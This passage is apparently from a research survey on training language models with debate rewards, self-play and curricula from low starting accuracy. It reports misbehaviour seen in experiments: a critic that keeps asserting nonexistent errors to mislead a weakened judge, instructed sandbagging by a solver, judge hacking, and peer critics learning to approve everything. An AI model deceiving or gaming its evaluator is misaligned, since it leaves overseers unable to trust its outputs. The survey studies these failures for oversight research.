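The solver could already solve the problems when it was instructed to give wrong answers. Early in training, it made unexplained leaps or gave answers that its own working did not support. Sometimes it revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about 20% of the training steps, it had learned to ignore the instruction, and its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a solver without it. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

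A hypothetical example shows why recovery can be fast. Suppose the policy ignores the instruction in 5% of its attempts and solves 65% of problems in those attempts, so its measured solve rate is about 3%. Every correct answer comes from ignoring the instruction, so a success in geometry makes the policy more likely to ignore it in algebra too. If training raises the rate of ignoring the instruction from 5% to 50%, the solve rate rises to about 33% without the policy learning any new mathematics.

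A policy that lacks the skill has to learn many separate things, since learning to subtract the overlap in counting problems does little for geometry. The judge's task probably differs as well. A deliberate error that contradicts the working above it is easy to notice, whereas a solver who sincerely forgets the overlap gives a coherent derivation of the wrong answer, 53.

The critic's behaviour did not always recover. When the researchers used the weakened judge and told both players to mislead it, the critic kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of these claims. The solver's accuracy still rose to roughly its usual peak. The reward corrected the solver because solving the problem helped it win, but the critic had no comparable incentive to be honest.

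The token limit in the Qwen3-30B experiment may have hidden skill in a similar way. A policy can raise its score under such a limit by learning to write shorter solutions, so some of the reported gain may come from shorter answers. To tell hidden skill from missing skill, researchers can remove the misleading instruction or the token limit before training and measure accuracy again. If accuracy jumps, the original score underestimated what the model could do.

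### Debate rewards without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues relied on a separate judge that was about as good as the policy at the start. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, came closer to pure peer judgement by giving the scoring to the models in training. They used four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with its own weights. For each problem, one randomly chosen copy writes a solution, another draw decides which copy criticises it, and a third decides which copy scores it. A score s of 3 means that the solution is correct, 2 that it has minor flaws, and 1 that it has a fatal mistake. The rewards are

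solver: (s − 1)/2, critic: (3 − s)/2.

They always add up to 1. The scorer gains nothing from either verdict and only loses a point if its score is unreadable.

After the model trained on 2,000 problems in mathematics, programming and science, its score on MATH-500 rose from 51.4% to 52.8%, or seven more correct answers out of 500. Gains on six other tests ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 points. The smallest was on GPQA, where the model started at 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is only weak evidence that a lower starting score reduces the gain, because the model gained 2 points on another science test where it started at 32.7%.

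These gains are small, but training with an answer key did not produce much larger ones under similar conditions. A debate method with verified rewards reached 52.6% on MATH-500, and majority-vote training reached 53.4%. The model had already been trained extensively, so it may have had little left to gain from 2,000 problems.

The largest improvement came when several copies of the model collaborated through AutoGen, a system for organising conversations between models. Training raised their score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 52.6% to 72.4%. The untrained model scored 84.0% when it worked alone, so the low starting score reflected trouble with the conversation rather than the mathematics, and training recovered part of a skill the model already had.

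In Xue and colleagues' experiments, peer judgement failed when either the critics or the scorers were removed. Without critics, the copies scored solutions directly and became steadily stricter, and rewards fell. When the scorers were removed and critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another, the copies learned to approve everything, and rewards rose towards the maximum. Both versions ended up less accurate than the untrained model. With the complete design, the average reward stayed near 0.5.

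*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model without an answer key. One model writes problems, solves them and judges the solutions. The problem writer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly. No critic argues before the judge, so this is self-play without debate. The method raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on 22 tests from 55.3% to 59.9%.

Much of that gain did not depend on rewarding solutions. When the researchers stopped training the solver and trained only the other two roles, the average still rose to 57.8%, a little over half of the full improvement. All three roles share the same weights, so practice in writing problems or giving scores in the required format can change how the model answers. The result shows that a competent model can improve in such a loop, but it is weaker evidence that the judge's verdicts taught the model to solve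 problems.

### Small debaters with strong supervision

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used smaller models and a more elaborate form of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had proposed it in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts and hides the flaw in one that nobody can easily check.

In their protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to split further, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a trusted oracle to check. In theory, an honest prover gains on average and a dishonest one loses, provided that both players respond well to each other and the subclaims are stable enough that small errors don't overturn the conclusion.

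Guan and Hou had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as the oracle, so the players' labels came from much more capable models. The estimator's penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the true label (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). An estimator that always outputs 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 each time, compared with up to 1 for a confident mistake.

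Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the probabilities stayed near 0.5. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy barely changed from the starting model. Its subclaims often drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, which made the oracle's labels noisier. Each of these failures violates an assumption of the theory.

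The researchers attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient training can learn, but their experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations. In the main run they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so it received 20 updates in 100 iterations, each with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. Still, the debates show a difficulty that longer training alone may not solve. A player that cannot produce relevant subclaims gives its opponent little to learn from, even when a strong oracle supplies the labels.

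### Competition with an answer key

The largest gain for a small model came from a method that checks every answer. In Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, two versions of a model compete on the same problem. One writes a draft, and the other reads a summary of it, without the final answer, before writing its own solution. They swap roles at every step. If c(a) is 1 when the draft is correct and 0 otherwise, and c(b) does the same for the second solution, the second model's reward is

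2c(b) + c(b)(1 − c(a)) + a small format reward.

A correct answer earns 2 points, or 3 if the rival was wrong. A wrong answer earns nothing beyond the format reward, however persuasive it is. A program checks both answers against the answer key, so the reward is verifiable.

The table shows accuracy on difficult mathematics problems that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Agon |
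|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23% | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 46% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 59% | 71% |

The smallest model gained most, but the comparison gives Agon an advantage. Agon's scores come from two attempts in sequence, with one model reading the other's draft, while the GRPO scores come from a single attempt. Giving the smallest GRPO model a second pass over its own work raised its score to 35%. Beliaev also reported Agon's score for whichever order of its two models did better on the test problems. The drafting model working alone is a fairer measure of solving ability, and it scored 46%, still 16 points above ordinary GRPO.

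Competition seems to have helped. A version with shared drafts but no bonus for beating the rival reached 46% with two passes, compared with 61% for the full method. Beliaev notes that the bonus also gives more weight to success after a bad draft, and that the experiments cannot separate this effect from competition. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The method does not help a model that starts out unable to solve any of the problems. Every correctness term in the reward contains c(b), so when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards can differ only because of format, and competition adds nothing. The experiments did not test this case, since even the smallest model solved almost a quarter of the problems before training.

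*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also limits debate practice to problems that the model already solves some of the time. The model samples several solutions to each problem, and the problem is discarded if all are right or all are wrong. For each remaining problem, the model reconsiders two of the solutions, and a program checks its revised answer.

Their mathematical model helps explain why discussion alone may not help. Let p_t be a copy's belief in the correct answer after round t. Under the model's assumptions, its expected value is

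E[p_t] = p_{t−1} + δ_{t−1}/(S_{t−1} + C).

S is the strength of the copy's existing beliefs, and C is the weight of the new evidence. The quantity δ measures whether the copy's own criticism adds more support to the correct answer than its previous belief would predict. If δ is 0, discussion with peers leaves the expected belief unchanged. If copies that read both 47 and 53 tend to find fault with the subtraction in the correct solution, δ is negative and discussion makes their answers worse. Training with an answer key can increase δ, but the peers have no independent way to determine whether it is positive or negative.

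### The missing experiment

The table compares the starting points. For Arcadia Alignment, it refers to selection among samples and not to training.

| Experiment | Policy at the start | Source of the reward | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, after imitating debates | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Two debaters with assigned answers | Judge's accuracy up 4 points |
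| Kenton and colleagues | Slightly below 66.7% | Frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Solver and critic | Peak of 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B on MATH | Strong, but limited to 768 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Solver and critic | Higher accuracy, more correct solutions rejected |
| Arcadia Alignment | Below 60% on chosen problems | Qwen3.6-35B | Solver, critic and rebuttal | Critic helped, improving it did not clearly help |
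| Xue and colleagues | 51.4% on MATH-500 | Copies of the policy | Solver, critic and scorer | 52.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 55.3% on 22 tests | The policy itself | Problem writer, solver and judge | 59.9% |
| Guan and Hou | Llama 1B to 8B, solve rate not reported | Labels from stronger models | Prover and estimator | Little learning |
| Beliaev | 23% for the smallest model | Answer key | Two rival solvers | 46% alone, 61% in two passes |

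No published experiment appears to have used a debate reward without an answer key to train a policy that really started near zero. Samanta and colleagues came closest with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 7.7% on MATH. They rewarded agreement after a discussion, and a tight token limit probably made the starting score understate the model's skill.

The existing runs suggest that a debate reward can recover a skill hidden by an instruction or a format, even when the model's initial score is low. They also suggest that when the policy already solves about two thirds of its problems, a critic can delay judge hacking long enough for real learning to continue. Neither result shows that debate can teach a model a skill it lacks.

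The solver-and-critic game would probably work differently if the solver's accuracy started near zero. If a policy solves 2% of its problems, a critic that condemns every solution is right 98% of the time. It would win nearly every exchange, so training would give it almost no incentive to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The solver would receive almost the same low reward for every attempt, and GRPO would amplify the few occasions when the judge accepted a solution by mistake. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, most of the solutions the critic faced were correct, so a critic that attacked every solution had to persuade a judge that could often tell the solution was right.

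## Starting from zero: rules, easier problems and self-made curricula

Unlike debate training, some kinds of self-play have started from nothing. Some relied on rules that decide who has won, while others gave the policy easier problems that it could already solve sometimes.

### Learning Go from random moves

DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo Zero without using any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a neural network that had random weights and so played at random. Before each move, the program searched 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of the game, the winner received +1 and the loser −1 under the rules of Go. Training then brought the network's moves closer to those found by the search and its forecasts closer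 to the actual results, which made the next search stronger.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After three hours it played like a beginner who greedily captures stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was better at first, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

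*Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of games and reinforcement learning, attributes this speed to the natural curriculum of self-play, which Irving and colleagues also hoped for in debate. Better network design also helped beat the older AlphaGo, but it cannot explain the win over the human-trained network, which had the same design.

A random player wins half its games against itself, so it gets a useful signal from the start. If a small change lets it win 51% of games against its unchanged self, it will win about 5,100 of 10,000 games, while equal players would each win 5,000, give or take 50. Playing many games therefore reveals an advantage that is hard to see in a few noisy results. But if a debate judge always falls for the same bad argument, repeating the debate makes the error look more certain.

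### A true winner is not always enough

In the strategy game StarCraft II, the rules also decide who wins, but a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a game lasts thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore began training their program AlphaStar with supervised learning from human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). They give the example of a policy that fights well with ground units. It will lose more often when it first builds aircraft, because it cannot use them yet, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile.

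AlphaStar's supervised agent already ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%. In a smaller test on one map, the full method reached a rating of 1,540. Training without human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. More training might have narrowed the gap, but self-play from scratch made little progress even though the game always reports the winner correctly.

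A debate judged by opinion has the same exploration problem as StarCraft, but no reliable way to determine the winner. A good refutation may need several correct steps in a row, and a clumsy attempt may convince the judge less than a confident assertion. Weak and strong judges may also reward different kinds of argument, whereas in Go the same scoring rule applies to beginners and champions.

Search carries a similar risk in debate. A debater that searched for the statement most likely to convince its judge would get better at finding the judge's weaknesses as well as good arguments. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, searches positions under the real rules of Go, and the results of finished games correct its forecasts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a model judge's competence limits what can be learned from its rewards. It also warns that long conversations between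 copies of a model can drift into the same few states whatever the topic, which would leave debaters with little new to learn from.

### Four methods that stayed at zero

Even a perfectly reliable answer key does not help a policy that never solves a problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh studied this case with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a path-finding task. The model receives a list of links that form a star, with branches leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. A program checks the answer. In the hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, the star has ten branches and each path has ten nodes.

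The researchers tried a simplified form of GRPO and three methods designed for scarce rewards:

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by completing the solution several times from before and after it, and comparing how often the completions succeed.
- Progress rewards do the same with completions from another model, called the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware training rewards the policy for getting at least one correct answer in a group, which should encourage variety.

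All four methods stayed at zero. VinePPO and progress rewards credit a step only if it changes the success rate. When no completion succeeds, the rate is zero before and after every step, so no step gets credit. Best-of-N-aware training gave failed attempts very large negative weights, and the policy began repeating the same characters.

The policy still failed with more capable provers, often filling its answers with repeated text. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these gave a non-zero score to about half of the steps or more. They suspect that the provers' approach was too different from the policy's. The same could happen in debate training, where a strong critic may identify good steps that a weak solver cannot continue from.

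### Which easier problems help

When half of the training problems were Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which have five branches and five nodes per path, ordinary training succeeded on the hard graphs too, with no change to the algorithm or the reward.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned | Success on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches, five nodes per path | To explore branches and go back | Yes |
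| Two branches, five nodes per path | To try two branches, then answer | No |
| Five branches, two nodes per path | To look up a single link | No |
| All three kinds | To solve every kind in the mixture | Yes |

With either unhelpful kind of easy problem, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. Trying two branches always works when there are only two, but rarely when there are ten. Looking up one link requires no search.

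Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the right easier problems teach the policy groups of actions that belong together, such as following a branch to its end and then returning to try another. The policy can then explore by combining these skills instead of choosing each token separately. A result from one of their provers supports this explanation, since it trained only on the five-by-five graphs but solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

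Practice on easier graphs can start the learning on harder ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model picks a branch at random and then follows each remaining link correctly half the time. It succeeds in about one in 40 attempts at a five-by-five graph, but only one in 2,560 at a ten-by-ten graph. With groups of five attempts, as in the experiment, only about one group in 500 on the harder task contains a success. If practice on the easier graphs raises the model's accuracy to 95% per link, it solves 6.6% of the hard graphs while still guessing the branch, and more than a quarter of the groups contain a success.

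The researchers could choose suitable graphs because they understood the task. When the right difficulty is unclear, they recommend including every available level. The approach requires a model that can already solve some of the easier problems, and they tested it on only one small model and one artificial task. They leave open whether it works as well in mathematics or programming.

A much larger robotics experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm without any demonstrations. At first it succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three sets of tasks and 0.4% on a fourth set of longer tasks. Training on only the first three sets raised its success rate on the longer tasks to 39.0%. After the researchers added the longer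 tasks to the training, its success rate across all four sets reached 74.4%, up from 1.6% before any of this training.

A solve rate of 2% is therefore not in itself too low for reinforcement learning. But here the simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded, which is equivalent to having a perfect judge. A judge with q = 0.6 would give a much weaker signal. The robot model also had broad reasoning skills before training, and it may have failed early on partly because the way of acting was unfamiliar.

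Training on easier problems can also hinder learning on harder ones. *POPE* (2026) reports that as a model begins to solve some easy problems during reinforcement learning, it becomes less able to solve other, hard ones. It attributes this to interference between tasks that share one policy, and adds guidance from human solutions to overcome it. The graph experiment may have avoided such interference because the useful easy graphs required the same procedure as the hard ones, which isn't guaranteed in a mixed collection of mathematics problems.

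### A teacher rewarded for a student's progress

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had a model write the easier problems itself. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one as the teacher and one as the student. To find hard problems, the researchers sampled 128 answers to every problem in their collections and kept the problems that the model never solved. They used half of these for training and half for testing.

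The method works as follows:

1. The teacher writes sets of 64 problems, each with an answer. It sees a list of topics but none of the hard problems.
2. A copy of the student trains briefly on each set, for ten steps at first. The teacher's answers serve as the key, even if they are wrong.
3. The researchers test the trained student on a sample of hard problems with known answers. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy minus the accuracy it had before practising. They average this over four training runs to reduce noise.
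4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write the kinds of problems that helped.
5. When the average improvement exceeds one percentage point, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and the researchers save the problems that produced it.

To test the saved problems, the researchers trained a fresh student on them and on the hard training problems. The hard problems came from MATH and HARP, two collections of competition problems. The figures below are for hard test problems the student had not trained on.

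| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, solved in 32 attempts | HARP, solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| With problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| With SOAR's problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| With the full MATH training set | 2.7% | 22.0% | 16.2% |

On MATH, SOAR's problems produced three quarters of the gain that came from adding 6,750 human-written problems. More computation alone didn't account for the gain. A student trained only on hard problems, with groups four times as large, solved just 12.4% of the MATH problems in 32 attempts. SOAR's problems also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that the teacher had never been rewarded for.

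The student still failed about 98% of its single attempts on the hard MATH problems. Its solve rate also did not start at exactly zero. A problem that the student solves 0.3% of the time has a 68% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 attempts, and a 9% chance of producing at least one in another 32. SOAR made rare successes more common, but this does not prove that it can create a skill from nothing.

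### Difficulty is a poor substitute for progress

In the table, the reward for the teacher trained on difficulty did not depend on the student's progress. If the student matched the teacher's answer in a fraction s of 32 attempts, the reward was 1 − s, or 0 if it never matched. A problem whose answer the student matched only once therefore earned almost the full reward. But a low match rate can mean either that the problem is hard or that the teacher's answer is wrong, and the reward is the same in both cases.

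Sundaram and colleagues trained three such teachers. One wrote problems that helped students little or not at all, and the teachers' problems became much less varied. Their problem sets scored 10.8 on a measure of the effective number of different ideas, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and at least 32 for teachers rewarded for student progress. The untrained model sometimes wrote problems as useful as those from the progress-rewarded teachers, but less reliably. This suggests that SOAR mainly sharpened an ability the model already had.

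The researchers conclude that for a stuck model, varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check SOAR's saved problems, and it found that 63% made mathematical sense and only 32.8% had a correct answer. Problems from the teachers rewarded for difficulty had correct answers 55% of the time but helped less. However, the researchers kept wrong answers only in problem sets that improved performance on real problems. Without that test, errors in a self-made answer key could do much more harm.

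SOAR therefore still uses ground-truth answers to 359 hard training problems in MATH and 714 in HARP. These answers determine the teacher's reward, and the fresh student also trains on them. The method also requires a lot of compute, with each run using 32 high-end processors for at least two days to train a student with only 3 billion parameters.

### Setting problems and voting on the answers

R-Zero, a method from 2025, does without known answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its loop. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the challenger's reward is

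min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. The solver then trains on the new problems with its own majority answers as labels, and the cycle repeats.

This rewards the challenger for adjusting the difficulty. It earns more from an easier problem when the solver's answers are scattered, and from a harder one when they all agree. But the reward measures only agreement. On the counting problem, where 60% of attempts give 53, the challenger earns 0.4 out of a possible 0.5 whether or not 53 is correct. The solver then trains on 53 as the correct answer, which carries the same risk of collapse as any majority-vote training.

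Li and colleagues measured average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Start | R-Zero after 3 rounds | R-Zero after 5 rounds | R-Diverse after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% | 56.5% |

Two more rounds of R-Zero erased nearly all of the smaller model's gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated problems. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the challenger can still reuse problems from earlier rounds or change the story while keeping the same mathematics. GPT-4o judged that 71% of new problems repeated earlier ones at first, and 84% later.

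R-Diverse keeps a record of old problems and penalises the challenger for returning to them. It translates each problem into a short program and compares the programs, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as similar to one about cars and wheels despite the different wording. The solver also practises some old problems so that it does not forget them. R-Diverse improves steadily even though it still uses majority labels, which suggests that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. Wrong labels could still become a problem in longer runs.

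Neither model started near zero, since both already solved nearly 90% of the problems in GSM8K. On the harder AIME 2025 contest, R-Diverse raised the smaller model's score from 6.2% to 11.0% but lowered the larger model's from 16.7% to 12.2%. The contest has only 30 problems, so these changes are weak evidence in either direction.

Smaller models may also run out of useful problems sooner. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to using software tools, reports that smaller models often stop improving after a few rounds. Sometimes they write problems that pass the automatic checks but help the solver improve very little.

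Other methods add information from outside the model. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists several sources, including labelled examples, documents that supply both questions and answers, and programs that check solutions by running them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines the correct answer. This prevents a wrong majority answer from being treated as correct, but does not guarantee a larger gain in another subject. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 46.4%, below R-Zero's best average.

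Reliable checking also makes it easier to select suitable problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) discards problems that the model always or never solves, as DAPO does, and gives the most weight to those solved once or twice in eight attempts. A vote cannot do this reliably, because it would reject a single correct answer if the other seven attempts all made the same error.

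### Self-judged practice on easier puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) combined easier problems with peer judgement, but without debate. It used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The puzzles get harder as the number of people grows. A model wrote solutions to puzzles with two or three people and judged each solution several times. Training then favoured solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged wrong.

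The results depended strongly on the starting model. Averaged over puzzles with two to eight people, Gemma 3 4B's solve rate rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, while Gemma 3 1B's rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles at the start before its own judgements help more than they harm. This is a rough estimate from a few models. The smaller model was probably also a worse judge, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether its solve rate or its judging limited its improvement.

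The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on larger puzzles that it had not practised. It started at 62.0% on puzzles with two or three people, and its score on those with six to eight rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. Training in stages from easier to harder puzzles raised its overall average to 44.8%, but repeated training on the same puzzles did almost as well, at 44.1%. With an answer key, the average reached 53.3%. Self-judged practice on easy problems can therefore bring some improvement on hard ones, if the model judges the easy ones well enough.

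### What a debate curriculum could borrow

No experiment appears to have combined these methods with a debate reward, so we can only infer their value for debate. The most promising idea is to begin with problems where even a weak judge can check the decisive objection. For example, the counting problem could use the numbers from 1 to 15 instead of 1 to 100. A solver that forgets that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5 would add the five multiples of 3 to the three multiples of 5 and answer 8. A critic can then list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, and the judge only has to count seven numbers. Easier problems make the solver more likely to be right and the judge more likely to notice when it is.

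The choice of problems would need care. No number from 1 to 10 is divisible by both 3 and 5, so a solver who adds the two lists gets the right answer. A policy that practised only on such problems would learn the mistake that produces 53. As with the graphs with two branches, a method that works on the easy problems fails on the hard ones. Including a range of difficulties would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to check that some of the problems have an overlap.

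SOAR suggests another safeguard: a team could measure progress on a few hundred hard problems with known answers, while debates supply the reward on a much larger set without answers. If a batch of debates made the policy more persuasive but no more accurate, the team would discard that batch. The problems with known answers would have to resemble the rest, and early progress might be too small to measure. In SOAR, an improvement of one percentage point was enough to promote a student, which is less than one extra problem in each sample of 64.

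A debate curriculum could borrow AlphaStar's practice of training against older versions of the players. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained only against their current selves were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions. Training against older opponents might help debaters keep the ability to expose lies that current opponents have stopped telling, but it would not correct a judge who accepts those lies.

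All of these ideas depend on the policy solving at least some problems. If it fails even the easiest ones that share the required skill, a curriculum cannot start, and the policy must get its first correct solutions from another source.

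## Supervised warm starts before debate training

Demonstrations are the most direct way to give a weak model its first correct solutions. In a warm start, people or a stronger model supply worked examples, and the policy learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and Kenton and colleagues used a policy that was already fine-tuned.

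The argument for preparing a weak debater in the same way depends on four claims about demonstrations: they can make correct answers likely enough to appear in samples, teach the answer format, teach the model to act as critic and judge, and raise its comparison accuracy, q. Experiments directly support the first two claims. The evidence that demonstrations teach the critic and judge roles is indirect, and the evidence that they raise comparison accuracy comes mainly from judges that were already strong.

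### Bringing correct answers within reach

Supervised fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, does not need the model to succeed occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) points out that a supervised update always contains the correct response, whatever the model would have written. If demonstrations raise the solve rate from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains a correct one rises from 1.6% to 81%. In the earlier model in which q depends on p, starting at 10% instead of 1% also reduces the number of rounds needed to reach 50% from about 128 to 13.

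The clearest evidence for supervised warm starts comes from a biology experiment. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match 8 to 15 cells, each described by its most active genes, to a shuffled list of cell types. The reward was 1 if every match was right, 0 if any was wrong, and −1 if the format was invalid. Without training on the task, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved none of the 1,095 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning alone stalled, and the responses grew much longer. When the model first learned from demonstrations written by OpenAI's o1 and then trained with reinforcement learning, it solved 32.9% of the puzzles, compared with 19.0% for o1.

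The stall probably had more than one cause. Fang and colleagues mention persistent formatting errors, but the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already followed the format in 94% of its answers. It labelled only 13.5% of individual cells correctly, and randomly assigning eight labels gets them all right on average once in 40,320 attempts. Supervised learning also accounts for much of the final accuracy. Two models fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning reached 24.8% and 29.7%. The reward came from known cell types, so the experiment supports a warm start before reinforcement learning in general but provides no evidence specific to debate.

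Earlier work found a similar threshold. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model writes solutions, trains on those that reach the known answer, and repeats. This worked with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but the smaller GPT-2 could not begin improving this way, even on arithmetic.

A large model may not need demonstrations. In 2025 DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The base model already solved about 16% of the problems in AIME 2024, so a group of 16 answers to a typical problem had a fair chance of including a correct one. R1-Zero became a strong solver, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a small set of demonstrations, which it called a cold start. Liu and colleagues also began their self-debate training from pretrained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters,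 and used verified answers as the reward. None of these models started out failing nearly every problem.

### Teaching the format and the roles

Demonstrations need to teach the model least when the warm start only covers the output format. Such a warm start reveals skill that the model already has. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the base model did not reliably put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, so the program that computed the reward could not always find them. A round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning fixed this.

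Debate requires skills beyond following a format. A critic has to quote the step it objects to, and a judge has to check the objection. Guan and Hou's provers lacked this sort of skill and wrote subclaims unrelated to the claim they were defending.

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a partial test of supervised warm starts, using the word game Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realising, while the defender tries to guess it. The researchers found that they could not rely on open models to follow the rules, so before self-play they trained the models to imitate only the winners' moves in GPT-4's games, which used up to 30,000 secret words.

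LLaMA-2-7B averaged 49.2 on a set of reasoning tests at the start, 50.2 after imitation and 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. A control model that imitated the games and then trained on ordinary instructions reached 51.2, about 1.4 points less than the self-play model. Self-play started from the imitation model, so it is unclear whether the model could have learned the game without imitation. A program decided who won by looking for the secret word, so the players had no judge to persuade.

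Arnesen and colleagues also taught their debaters the form of a debate before self-play. They mixed in one general instruction example for every two debate examples to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions. This matters for peer judgement because a judge has to follow a checking procedure.

### Base and fine-tuned models under a majority-vote reward

No experiment appears to have compared debate training with and without a warm start. In the closest comparison, He et al. trained two pairs of models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the most common answer.

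| Model | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | Improved at first, collapsed later |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuning on solutions from R1 | Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 |

Reward accuracy is the share of answers that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. It can be high even when the policy is wrong. If eight answers to the counting problem are all different and all wrong, one wins the vote by chance and is wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 87.5%. Reward accuracy falls to zero when the policy gives the same wrong answer every time. A score above 0.8 therefore shows that the distilled model had not converged on the same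 wrong answers, but not that it solved 80% of the problems.

The fine-tuned models also had more mathematical training, which makes the cause hard to identify. DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version with extra mathematical pretraining, rather than from the general base model in the table. When He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B itself, it was stable even without fine-tuning on demonstrations. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had been fine-tuned but not specialised in mathematics, reached full agreement by about step 180, much like the base model. In the Qwen family, mathematical training explains the pattern better than supervised fine-tuning does.

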